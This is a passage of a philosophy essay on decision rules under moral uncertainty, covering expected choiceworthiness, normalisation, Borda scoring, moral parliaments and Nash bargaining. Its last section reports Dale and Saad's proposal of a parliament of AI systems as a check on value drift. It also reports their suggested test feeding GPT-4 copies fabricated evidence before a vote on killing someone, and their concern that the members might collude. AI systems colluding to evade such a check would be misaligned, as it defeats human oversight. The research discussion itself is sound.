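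Carlsmith illustrates the third part with someone who is eating pork chops when she hears about a man who keeps his dog in a cramped crate and plans to eat it. She is horrified, but then she remembers that farms keep pigs in similar conditions and finds that she feels very little for them. After some thought, she realises that her sympathies follow her culture's attitudes, and that in a culture that brutalised dogs she would have gone along with it.

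This is Cohen's predicament again, but Carlsmith does not think the discovery settles what she should do. She could accept that she cares only about the animals her culture favours. Or she could look more closely at what upset her about the dog, decide that it was the suffering, and stop eating pork from such farms. Carlsmith thinks that what people value depends partly on what they choose to do, so if she stops because of the pigs' suffering, she counts as caring about pigs even if her feelings never change.

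This is a better reason to systematise than a taste for order, and it answers part of MacIntyre's charge, since a person who has examined her commitments is not acting on a whim. But Carlsmith concedes that self-examination is only one value among others and that some people will not care about it. He also admits that anti-realists have trouble explaining what it means to get ethics right. For example, a slaveholder might see exactly what he is doing and choose to go on. Carlsmith expects that anti-realists can explain in many cases why such a person is making a mistake, but he does not explain how in these essays.

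## Weighing frameworks by how credible each one is

A person can live by one framework and still suspect that another is correct. People often act on their doubts about facts, for instance by insuring a house that will probably never burn down. Some philosophers think doubts about morality should affect our actions in the same way, while others disagree. Philosophers in the first group have proposed metanormative rules for deciding what to do when unsure which ethical theory is correct. Most of these rules combine the agent's credence in each theory with each option's choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for the option according to that theory.

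### Two rules

The simplest rule is My Favourite Theory, on which an agent should do whatever the theory she finds most credible permits. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, notes that many people already live like this. They call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to do what their theory requires.

The main rival is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The agent works out a weighted average for each option and picks the option with the highest:

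EC(A) = P(T₁) × C₁(A) + P(T₂) × C₂(A) + … + P(Tₙ) × Cₙ(A)

Here P(T₁) is her credence in the first theory and C₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to that theory. The calculation is the same as for expected value, with theories in place of possible outcomes.

In Gustafsson's example, an agent has a credence of 1/2 + e in one theory and 1/2 − e in another, where e is a positive number below 1/4. She can go up, which is worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, or down, which is worth 4 on both. The expected choiceworthiness of going up is (1/2 + e) × 5 + (1/2 − e) × 1 = 3 + 4e, and that of going down is 4. If e is 0.1, her credences are 0.6 and 0.4, and going up scores 3.4. She should go up according to My Favourite Theory but down according to the averaging rule.

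Sartre's student could face a choice like this. Suppose he has a credence of 0.6 in the morality of personal devotion and 0.4 in the wider morality that favours his country. He might either give his mother all his time (going up) or stay with her but also work for the Resistance (going down). The second option is slightly worse according to the morality of devotion and much better according to the wider morality, but My Favourite Theory doesn't take the size of these differences into account.

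### Arguments for averaging

MacAskill and colleagues argue that we should treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. Suppose a bet pays $1 if the thousandth digit of pi is a 7. Someone who has not worked out the digit should pay up to ten cents for the bet, even though the answer is a necessary truth. They also describe Sophie, who is sure she should not eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If only doubts about facts mattered, she might need to work out which kind of doubt she has before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

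Averaging also allows compromise. Another of their characters, Susan, is evenly divided over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. Option A is permissible if their welfare does not matter and extremely wrong if it does, and option C is the reverse. Option B is slightly wrong either way. My Favourite Theory permits A and C but not B. Yet B seems the sensible choice, because it ensures that Susan avoids a terrible wrong.

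What My Favourite Theory recommends also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. Under My Favourite Theory, she should kill the one. Then she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each a credence of 0.3. The other theory is now her favourite, so she should not kill, although killing is still right according to both versions of utilitarianism.

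Gustafsson and Olle Torpman suggested counting two theories as one only if the agent is certain that she will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. She is unsure how much more, so she has a credence of 0.01 in each of 98 versions. Her remaining credence of 0.02 is in utilitarianism. The versions differ only in rare cases, but that is enough for them to count as separate theories. Under My Favourite Theory, Tracy would then have to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions opposed it. Gustafsson answers that anyone who thinks these versions belong together must have some principle for grouping theories, and that My Favourite Theory could use that principle instead. This reply is fair, but it leaves the principle unspecified.

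### Comparing stakes between theories

The averaging rule has a serious problem of its own. It requires intertheoretic comparisons, which are claims that more is at stake in a choice according to one theory than according to another. Most theories do not include such claims. At best, a theory puts options on an interval scale, like Celsius, where the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary and only the relative sizes of differences are meaningful.

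Suppose the student can also leave for England, which is worth 1 on the morality of devotion and 5 on the wider morality. The expected choiceworthiness of his three options is 3.4 for giving his mother all his time, 4 for working for the Resistance at home and 2.6 for leaving. If we multiply all the wider morality's values by ten, its claims about the options don't change, but the three results become 7, 18.4 and 20.6, so he should leave.

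When theories are weighed by credence, the result can depend heavily on how their units of value are compared. Total utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarians by the average. For example, a couple might be deciding whether to have a child whose well-being would be 50, in a world of eight billion people whose average is 60. The birth is a gain of 50 units on the total view and a loss of just over a billionth of a unit on the average view. If the units are equal, the couple should have the child unless their credence in the total view is below about one in forty billion. If they instead match the two theories in an imaginary world with 10¹⁰⁰ people, as MacAskill and colleagues consider doing, the average view determines almost every real choice, so both methods treat the theories unfairly.

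Utilitarians and prioritarians both think that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one, but using this agreement to match their units gives a different exchange rate for every age. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a drug that gives each patient nine more years of life, and a prioritarian who measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. If the patients are 16, saving one of them is worth 9 on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale, so one prioritarian unit would equal nine utilitarian units. If the patients are 64, the utilitarian value is still 9 but the prioritarian value is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit would equal about 17 utilitarian units.

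### Variance normalisation

MacAskill and colleagues think people can often compare theories, but they propose variance normalisation for cases in which people cannot. This method rescales each theory's values so that all the theories have the same variance, which measures how widely values are spread around their average. To do this, one subtracts the theory's average value from the value of each option and divides the result by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

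The morality of devotion gives the student's options values of 5, 4 and 1. These have an average of 3.33 and a standard deviation of 1.70, so giving his mother all his time gets a normalised value of (5 − 3.33) ÷ 1.70 = 0.98. For the wider morality, the table uses the enlarged values, which have an average of 33.3 and a standard deviation of 17.0.

| Option | Devotion | Wider morality | Devotion, normalised | Wider morality, normalised | Expected value |
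|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give his mother all his time | 5 | 10 | 0.98 | −1.37 | 0.04 |
| Work for the Resistance at home | 4 | 40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Leave for England | 1 | 50 | −1.37 | 0.98 | −0.43 |

Working for the Resistance at home now ranks first, as it did before anyone multiplied the values by ten, because the choice of units no longer affects the ranking.

Normalising by variance is meant to give each theory an influence that depends only on the agent's credence in it. Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that put nearly every act at one extreme or the other. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act is forcing ten billion people to live in agony, and 1% in a theory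 on which every lie is absolutely wrong. If Lockhart's proposal is applied to all possible acts, a lie is as bad on the second theory as that mass torture is on the first, so she should not lie even to save her family from a murderer. Normalising by variance greatly reduces this distortion. Other philosophers have tried to secure fair influence by modelling the choice as a bargain between the theories.

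### Theories that only rank options

Some theories only rank options, so they have no differences in value to rescale. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's is probably one of them. Kant regarded murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask whether the first gap is bigger than the second. For such theories, MacAskill and colleagues borrow the Borda rule from the study of voting. An option's score on a theory is the number of available options that are worse minus the number that are better. For each option, the agent multiplies its score on each theory by her credence in that theory and adds up the results.

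They illustrate the rule with Julia, a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd will riot and several people will die. She can convict him, order a retrial, which would make a riot much less likely, or acquit him. Her credences are as follows:

- 0.35 in a form of utilitarianism that ranks conviction first, a retrial second and acquittal last;
- 0.34 in common-sense morality, which ranks a retrial first, acquittal second and conviction last;
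- 0.31 in a deontological theory that ranks acquittal first, a retrial second and conviction last.

Under My Favourite Theory, the judge should follow the moral theory she finds most credible, which here means convicting an innocent man. The Borda rule scores each option by how all the theories rank it, weighted by how credible she finds each theory. A retrial scores 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60. A retrial seems the right answer, since she is certain that it is at least second best.

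The Borda rule is less convincing when theories provide more than a ranking. It implies that the student should give his mother all his time, because it doesn't account for how close the Resistance comes to being best on both theories. Its scores also change when two versions of the same act are listed as separate options.

### Gustafsson's argument about plans

Gustafsson once defended My Favourite Theory, partly because it needs no comparisons between theories. He now rejects it because following it can be worse according to every theory the agent takes seriously.

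His argument uses abstract options, but the student's case can illustrate it. Suppose the student has a credence of 0.5 in each morality. He is about to read a new argument that will raise his credence in one of them to 0.6, but he does not know which. If the new argument supports devotion, he will have to choose between giving his mother all his time and working for the Resistance at home. If it supports the wider morality, he will have to choose between leaving for England and working for the Resistance at home. The options keep their original values, between 1 and 5.

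If he follows My Favourite Theory, he will give his mother all his time in the first case and leave in the second. The probability that devotion is correct and the argument supports it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing this by 0.5, the probability that devotion is correct, gives a 0.6 probability that the argument will support devotion if devotion is correct. The plan is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on the morality of devotion and, because the case is symmetrical, 3.4 on the wider morality too. But working for the Resistance whatever he reads is worth 4 on both, so he can know that his plan is worse without knowing which morality is correct or comparing the two.

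It is odd that his options depend on what he reads, so Gustafsson gives a longer version in which a random event determines the agent's options after she has read the argument. With the same credences, each theory values the plan that follows My Favourite Theory at 5.3 and an alternative at 6.

The student could avoid this problem by deciding in advance to work for the Resistance and sticking to that decision whatever he reads. Gustafsson objects that a conscientious person does not ignore moral evidence. He also sees no reason why earlier plans should have special authority later.

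The argument also counts against the Borda rule and variance normalisation if they are applied only to the options available at the time. With two options, both rules favour the more credible theory. Gustafsson thinks any rule that avoids comparisons will do the same, since it can use only the fact that two theories disagree and one is slightly more credible. Including options from elsewhere in the plan can avoid the bad plan, but then options the student can no longer take will affect what he should do. MacAskill and colleagues include all possible options, weighted by the agent's most basic prior probabilities. Gustafsson replies that the probabilities someone started with do not plausibly determine what she should do now.

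Maximising expected choiceworthiness never leads to such a plan, provided the agent always uses the same exchange rate between theories, but that rate may be arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that all theories might measure choiceworthiness on one universal scale. Gustafsson answers that there would then be many versions of utilitarianism, differing only in how much everything matters, and that the standard arguments for utilitarianism do not favour any one of them. He concludes that averaging may still be the best approach, even if its results are partly arbitrary. This is uncomfortable for the student, because setting a rate between the two moralities is very close to deciding how much he owes his mother compared with his country.

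### Small credences and enormous stakes

Under the averaging rule, a theory can affect the agent's decision even if she thinks it is probably false. Peter Singer argues that failing to give a large share of one's income to people in extreme poverty is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that about $3,200 can save a child's life. They think it would be wrong to refuse to spend that much even for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, and they infer that anyone with a credence of at least 0.1 in Singer's conclusion should give. They are less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance, so someone with a credence below 0.01 might be justified in keeping the money.

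This seems reasonable, but the same reasoning can lead to fanaticism, in which a barely credible theory determines what the agent should do because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Suppose Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism but has a 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. One per cent of an infinite wrong is still infinite, so under this rule he should let the ten people die. But he should also have some tiny credence in a theory on which letting them die is infinitely wrong, and in others on which each option is infinitely right. The expected choiceworthiness of both options is then undefined, so the rule can't rank them.

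MacAskill and colleagues reply that ordinary decision theory has the same problem, since nobody can be certain that an infinitely good heaven does not exist, and they expect one solution to work for both. This is a fair reply, but they admit that nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution. They also suggest that theories with absolute prohibitions may only rank options, in which case Doug can use the Borda rule. This works only if believers in absolute prohibitions make no claim about how much worse lying is.

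In *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, Côté (2023) argues that, on very minimal definitions of a moral theory, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and every rule for acting under moral uncertainty must give pathological results in some cases. Even if he is right, an agent may prefer a rule that goes wrong only in situations she is unlikely to meet.

Finite stakes can also dominate a decision if they are large enough. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls this "swamping" and points out that any method sensitive to stakes is open to it. My Favourite Theory avoids swamping only because it ignores stakes.

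### Using the agent's desires instead

Makins accepts the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty but thinks its defenders have misapplied it, because decision theory normally starts from what an agent wants, whereas expected choiceworthiness uses values taken from the theories. He proposes replacing each theory's value for an option with how strongly the agent desires that option, supposing the theory is true, and keeping the rest of the formula the same.

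In one of his examples, a lottery winner is deciding whether to give money to the Malaria Consortium, a charity, or to close relatives. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory that values the gift to the charity at 1,000 and the gift to her relatives at 10, and 0.6 in a family-centred theory that values them at 40 and 60. The expected choiceworthiness of giving to the charity is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and that of giving to her relatives is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. On Makins's rule, she would first ask how much she would want each option if each theory were true. Suppose she would want to give to the charity with strength 50 and to her relatives with strength 30 if the impartial theory were true, and with strengths 20 and 60 if the family-centred one were. The charity would then score 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32, and her relatives 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 48.

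All the numbers now measure one person's desires, so the agent does not need an exchange rate between theories. She can also imagine that the Ten Commandments are binding and ask how much she would then want to lie, even though the commandments do not assign values to acts. The philosopher Richard Bradley denies that we can compare desires across different suppositions. Makins replies that we make similar comparisons between beliefs. For example, we can ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test.

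This removes much of the technical difficulty, but it also changes the question. A person who cares little about morality can follow Makins's rule perfectly by acting selfishly. Makins accepts this because his rule is about how to pursue one's aims rationally, not which aims to have. The student wants to know what a conscientious son should do. He could consult his desires on each supposition, but he might reasonably wonder whether they were strong enough, and he could not use Makins's rule to find out.

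### Frameworks that may not supply numbers

Classic utilitarianism and Goodman's consequentialist reading of Buddhist ethics both give each option a numerical value, in principle. Husserl's early ethics ranks options, but its laws do not determine how much better one option is than another.

His later ethics is much harder to represent. If ordinary goods have no weight against a value rooted in love, an agent might have to give that value infinite weight, and even a small credence in the theory would lead to fanaticism again. When two such values conflict, neither outranks the other, so the theory does not rank the student's options.

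MacAskill and colleagues suggest a way to handle theories with gaps in their rankings. The agent considers every set of numbers that fits the rankings the theory does contain, and prefers an option only if it comes out ahead on all of them. But they note that a credence of just 0.0001 in a theory on which nobody can compare one person's well-being with another's could then stop her from concluding that she should save a hundred people rather than prevent someone else's headache. This is because one set of numbers that fits the theory makes preventing the headache a trillion times more valuable. They propose normalising each set of numbers by its variance, which limits the influence of a theory in which she has so little credence. Similarly, a student with slight credence in Husserl's later ethics could let his other theories decide, but one who fully accepted it would get no answer.

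Virtue ethics fits the formula only roughly. Hursthouse's definition separates the acts a virtuous person would do from the rest, which can be treated as a ranking with two levels. But a small rudeness and a great cruelty would then rank equally. A virtue ethicist could rank acts more finely by how cruel or dishonest they are, though she would need practical wisdom to do so. If two virtuous people in the student's position could choose differently, staying and leaving would tie, and the choice would depend on his other theories.

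The Buddhist precepts forbid certain acts without ranking them, much as the Ten Commandments do. Buddhists also judge an act largely by its intention, so fighting out of compassion and fighting out of hatred would have to count as separate options. But the student could not simply decide to fight without hatred.

Meditation and bracketing are methods, so they have no verdicts to weigh, but they may change a person's credences or help him notice an option he had missed. Under Makins's rule, someone could include Buddhist or Husserlian guidance without first turning it into numbers, by asking what he would want if it were correct. But according to these traditions, practice changes what people want, so a beginner may be a poor judge of what he would want.

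## Letting frameworks vote or bargain

Averaging across theories requires an exchange rate between them, and Sartre's student had no principled way to set one. But people with different values often decide what to do without one, by voting or bargaining. Several philosophers have therefore suggested that someone who is unsure which ethical theory is correct should imagine delegates for each theory and do what the delegates would decide.

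### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom described the basic procedure in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), a blog post on his work with Toby Ord. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote, and the agent does whatever the parliament decides.

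With ordinary voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates would win every time, and its delegates would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that chance will settle the vote, with each option's probability equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority can gain from a deal with a small minority. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, so the agent never acts on an unpopular option because of an unlucky draw.

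Bostrom imagined someone with a credence of 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates would get their way on most issues, but the utilitarians could give up their influence on those issues in return for getting their way on the few they care about most. The person might then give part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom called the model a metaphor and did not think it exactly correct.

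Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed the proposal and called the imagined lottery "proportional chances voting". In their main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The pie would be best for her own welfare and the curry worst. Her credences give a parliament of 100 these members:

- 40 delegates for a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare;
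- 30 for one that also counts the welfare of vertebrates such as pigs;
- 10 for one that counts all animals, including clams;
- 20 for a deontological theory that forbids eating pork.

My Favourite Theory recommends the pie, although Kira is 60% confident that eating it is wrong. The linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

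That prediction is doubtful. Curry is the worst option for the 40 delegates who count only human welfare, so in a single vote nobody can offer them a reason to support it. They might do better to vote for linguine with the 30 vertebrate-welfare delegates, and those 70 votes would defeat curry.

Newberry and Ord also argue that averaging is bad at finding compromises. Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 1 on one theory, the reverse is true on another, and option C is worth 5 on both. Averaging never selects C, whatever the credences or the exchange rate. But delegates who expect a lottery and care about expected value would reject C too, because with 50 delegates on each side, a lottery between A and B is worth 5.5 on both theories. A parliament can still find compromises better than the lottery, but it needs a rule for choosing among them.

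### Splitting resources by credence

A simpler idea is for the agent to divide her resources among the theories in proportion to her credence in each, and to spend each share as that theory recommends. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) calls this Proportionality. In the paper's example, Jane is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. If her credences are 0.6 and 0.4, then under Proportionality she should divide the money 60–40.

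Averaging rarely supports such a split. Suppose that, on each theory, a dollar for its preferred cause is worth five times as much as a dollar for the other. Giving everything to deworming then has an expected choiceworthiness of 340, compared with 308 for the 60–40 split. Kaczmarek and colleagues still find the split intuitive. They report that Open Philanthropy, which gives away Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's money, appears to follow a similar policy.

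The intuition about charity may be a bias. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd notes that many investors spread their savings evenly over whatever funds they are offered, which seems irrational. But he says his intuition about charity survives reflection much better than any he has about investments.

Proportionality has clearer failures. Suppose the only way to save two strangers from a trolley is to push a man with a heavy backpack in front of it. An agent with a credence of 0.1 in a theory that requires the push and 0.9 in one that forbids it cannot divide the act in proportion to those credences.

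Splitting money between theories can also waste all of it. In a case called Procreation, Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which it is gravely wrong to create anyone. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or bed nets against malaria. If she divides her savings between fertility treatment and contraception, the effects cancel out, and on both theories the result is no better than doing nothing. Funding bed nets would be better on both theories.

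### How the theories could trade

Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the fractions of Jane's money that go to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that her donation is worth 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* on total utilitarianism and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* on anti-natalism. Splitting the money equally between fertility treatment and contraception is worth 0 on both theories, while spending it all on nets is worth 3 on both.

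Two representatives who each controlled half the money would still not buy nets without a binding contract. If the anti-natalist bought nets, the utilitarian would achieve 6.5 by funding fertility treatment and only 3 by buying nets as well. If the anti-natalist funded contraception, the utilitarian would achieve 0 with fertility treatment and −3.5 with nets. Fertility treatment is better for the utilitarian either way, and the anti-natalist has the same reason to fund contraception.

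Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, had already proposed modelling moral uncertainty as bargaining without a vote. They use a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which starts from the disagreement point, the outcome if the parties reach no deal. For each possible deal, one works out how much each party gains over that outcome and multiplies the gains together. The parties choose the deal with the largest product, and nobody has to accept a loss. For two theories, the simplest version maximises

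(C₁(A) − C₁(D)) × (C₂(A) − C₂(D))

where D is the disagreement point. The rule tends to favour equal gains. For example, gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 2 and 6 have a product of 12.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use this version, with the proportional split as the disagreement point. In Procreation, that makes the product (3*m*)² − (10*f* − 10*c*)², which is largest when all the money goes to nets. If we multiplied every anti-natalist value by ten, every product would be ten times larger and nets would still win, whereas averaging the rescaled values would send all the money to contraception. Because the size of a theory's units does not affect the bargaining result, a barely credible theory cannot determine a decision by attaching enormous stakes to it.

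For choices between separate options, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a chance of deciding equal to the agent's credence in the view it represents. In their Mining Safari case, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves the animals inside it and drowns the others. Partially blocking both kills them all, and blocking neither leaves some of each alive. The agent splits its credence equally between Peter Singer's view, on which all the animals count equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. The last two columns of the table below average the two views, with a giraffe's life worth the same on both views in the first column and a canary's life worth the same on both in the second.

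| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view | Average, giraffes equal | Average, canaries equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Partially block both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a deal, Singer's representative would block B and Kagan's would block A. An even chance of these two outcomes is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Singer's representative would therefore refuse a deal to block A, which is worth only 10 to him, and Kagan's would refuse a deal to block B, which is worth only 5 to her. Both would accept a deal to block neither, which is worth 16 to him and 8 to her. This is also the solution under Nash's rule.

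Averaging favours blocking B if a giraffe is the common unit and blocking A if a canary is. Bargaining's apparent advantage here depends on a discrepancy in the example. Kaczmarek and colleagues also state that 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive if the agent blocks neither shaft, which would make the values 18 and 9. With those figures, averaging also favours blocking neither, whichever unit we use.

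The student's case shows the advantage better. Suppose he has credences of 0.6 in the morality of devotion and 0.4 in the wider morality. A lottery with those odds between giving his mother all his time and leaving for England is worth 3.4 on the first morality and 2.6 on the second. Working for the Resistance at home is worth 4 on both, and Nash's rule selects it. Multiplying the wider morality's values by ten made England the best option under averaging, but it does not change the result under Nash's rule.

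When no deal is possible, as with the man and his backpack, the lottery leaves a 10% chance that the agent should push him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version, in which the agent does whatever is most likely to win after the bargaining, so she should leave the man alone.

### Ownership and trade over time

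In Lloyd's account, each theory's representative owns a share of the agent's working hours as well as her money. He imagines Kathleen, who is divided between a theory that favours donations to global health charities and one that favours research on climate change. The global health representative could sell some of its share of Kathleen's hours to the climate representative in return for money. Kathleen would then spend more of her career on climate research than she would under a simple split, but all her donations would go to global health.

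Representatives can also trade control of one decision for control of another. In Lloyd's example, an agent with two equally credible theories has 100 units of money to spend now and 100 later. The first theory's most valuable option is available only now, and the second's is available only later. Splitting the money each time is worth 750 on each theory. If the first theory's representative controls all the spending now and the second's controls all of it later, the result is worth 1,100 on each.

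Someone with a slight credence in a demanding theory has to do less under this approach. MacAskill and colleagues argued that a credence of 0.1 in Singer's view of poverty is enough reason to give. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a man who is saving for his dream car and is fairly confident that giving the money away is admirable but optional. If his credence in Singer's view is 0.1, he may give away a tenth of his savings and spend the rest on the car. He may also give it all away, since the representative of common-sense morality doesn't object.

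### Where bargaining starts and how to count the parties

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points, including a lottery weighted by credence, the worst available result for each theory, and the result of doing nothing. In Mining Safari all of these lead to blocking neither shaft, but in other cases the choice of disagreement point matters. Lloyd describes a donor with a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours global health and 0.4 in one that favours future generations. If the first theory is risk-averse, its representative may prefer 36% of the money for certain to a 60% chance of all of it. With the lottery as the disagreement point, the parties then settle on about half each. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should lose money because it is risk-averse, and giving each representative a fixed share at the outset prevents this.

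His solution is fairer in this case, but it works only if the agent has something to divide. For an all-or-nothing decision, he and his co-authors fall back on the lottery.

In a parliament, it makes no difference whether utilitarianism has 90 delegates or each of ten similar versions has nine. Nash's rule in its simplest form lacks this advantage. Suppose Jane divides her credence of 0.5 in total utilitarianism equally among ten versions that agree about all her options. The product now includes ten utilitarian gains and one anti-natalist gain, and it is largest when about 17% of her money goes to fertility treatment, even though she has changed only how she counts theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by raising each gain to the power of the agent's credence in the theory, so ten small credences have the same effect as one large one.

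### The order and grouping of decisions

Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament's choices can go in a circle. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates. The first ranks A above B above C, the second B above C above A, and the third C above A above B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the parliament first compares A with B and then compares the winner with C, it chooses C. If it starts with B and C, it chooses A.

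The outcome of bargaining also depends on whether decisions are grouped together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. On one of her theories, killing the one is slightly better than letting two die, and preventing extinction is a much better cause than homelessness. On the other, killing is much worse and helping homeless people is slightly better. If the theories' representatives bargain over both decisions together, they agree that she should let the two die and fund extinction prevention. If they bargain over each decision separately, neither has anything to trade. Jenny might then kill the one and give to homeless people, which is much worse than the deal on both theories. Gustafsson similarly objected that following My Favourite Theory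 could lead to a plan that was worse on every theory.

Bargaining over every decision in a lifetime at once would solve the problem, but nobody could do it. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that the agent consider every plan she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both acts together, so she should follow the deal. This is sensible, although it makes the right choice depend partly on how far ahead a person can plan.

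### Whether theories can be agents

A theory has no interests of its own, so someone has to decide how its delegate would behave. This is easy for utilitarianism, because a utilitarian delegate will accept any deal that leads to a better outcome. It is harder for Kant's theory, because Kant did not think that preventing other wrongs made a lie permissible. Suppose a Kantian delegate is offered votes against murder in return for tolerating a few lies. If he refuses every such deal, the theory loses influence because of its content, but if he accepts, he may no longer represent Kant.

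The delegates must also have false beliefs. Those in Bostrom's parliament must never learn that the lottery is imaginary. Lloyd's representatives believe that all their contracts will hold, but when the agent's credences change, Lloyd recalculates what they would have agreed to if she had always had her current credences. A representative who made concessions early on may therefore never receive what was promised in return. Lloyd accepts this because he thinks an agent should not have to obey theories she has abandoned.

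The models can still be useful despite these difficulties, because a person can ask which of two decisions matters more on each theory without imagining that the theories are people. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard it as an open question whether bargaining is better than averaging with an exchange rate based on the structure of each theory, as in variance normalisation. In an earlier abstract (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, 2023), they tentatively preferred averaging.

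### Proposals for AI systems

Bargaining representatives would never choose an option when another was better on every theory. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes a way of averaging that can choose the worse option. Its example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The robot can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Under act utilitarianism, choosing the left room has a value of 1 and choosing the right has a value of 0. Under two-level utilitarianism, in which an agent normally follows rules and calculates consequences only when no rule applies, the values are 4 and 3.

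The robot starts with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, but it has too little computing power to calculate consequences reliably. Szabo and Modgil therefore adjust the credences separately for each action. The credences stay the same for the left room, which scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the right room, the robot can apply the second theory's rule about saving lives, so the credences become about 0.13 and 0.87 and the score is about 2.61. The robot goes right, although going left is better under both theories. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires an aggregation rule to respect unanimous preferences.

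Szabo and Modgil defend the result as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The result seems more like a reason not to adjust credences this way. If the robot cannot predict how many people the insulin would save, it is uncertain about a fact, so it should change its estimate of the left room's value under each theory.

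Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, propose a parliament whose members are real AI systems. They worry that a powerful system might change its values after encountering an argument that evolution, not moral truth, explains people's values. They would give power only to a group of systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. An argument that misled one member would probably not mislead the rest, so the group would usually do nothing, and people could correct that later.

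Dale and Saad suggest a test in which three copies of the language model GPT-4 are given different moral views and fabricated evidence that the belief that premature death is bad has an evolutionary origin that undermines it. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a hypothetical person in return for a slightly larger budget. Dale and Saad note that the members might collude or succumb to groupthink, and that the approach is poorly suited to emergencies, because a parliament controlling a car on a motorway cannot safely do nothing.

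## Reaching reflective equilibrium between principles and judgements

Weighing, voting and bargaining all start from the agent's credences. If Sartre's student has a credence of 0.6 in the morality of devotion, these methods help him act on it, but not work out whether it is reasonable. The usual way to do that is to adjust principles and considered judgements until they fit each other, a state called reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this method as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. Many philosophers use it without ever mentioning it when they test principles against examples and then change one or the other.

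### From logic to ethics

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955, in a discussion of logic. We justify a rule of inference by showing that it fits the inferences we accept, and we justify an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule. Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, quotes the passage in which Goodman admits that this looks circular but calls the circle "virtuous". If a rule permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, we amend the rule. If an inference breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend, we reject the inference. Goodman thought that neither rules nor inferences need any justification beyond the agreement we reach in this way.

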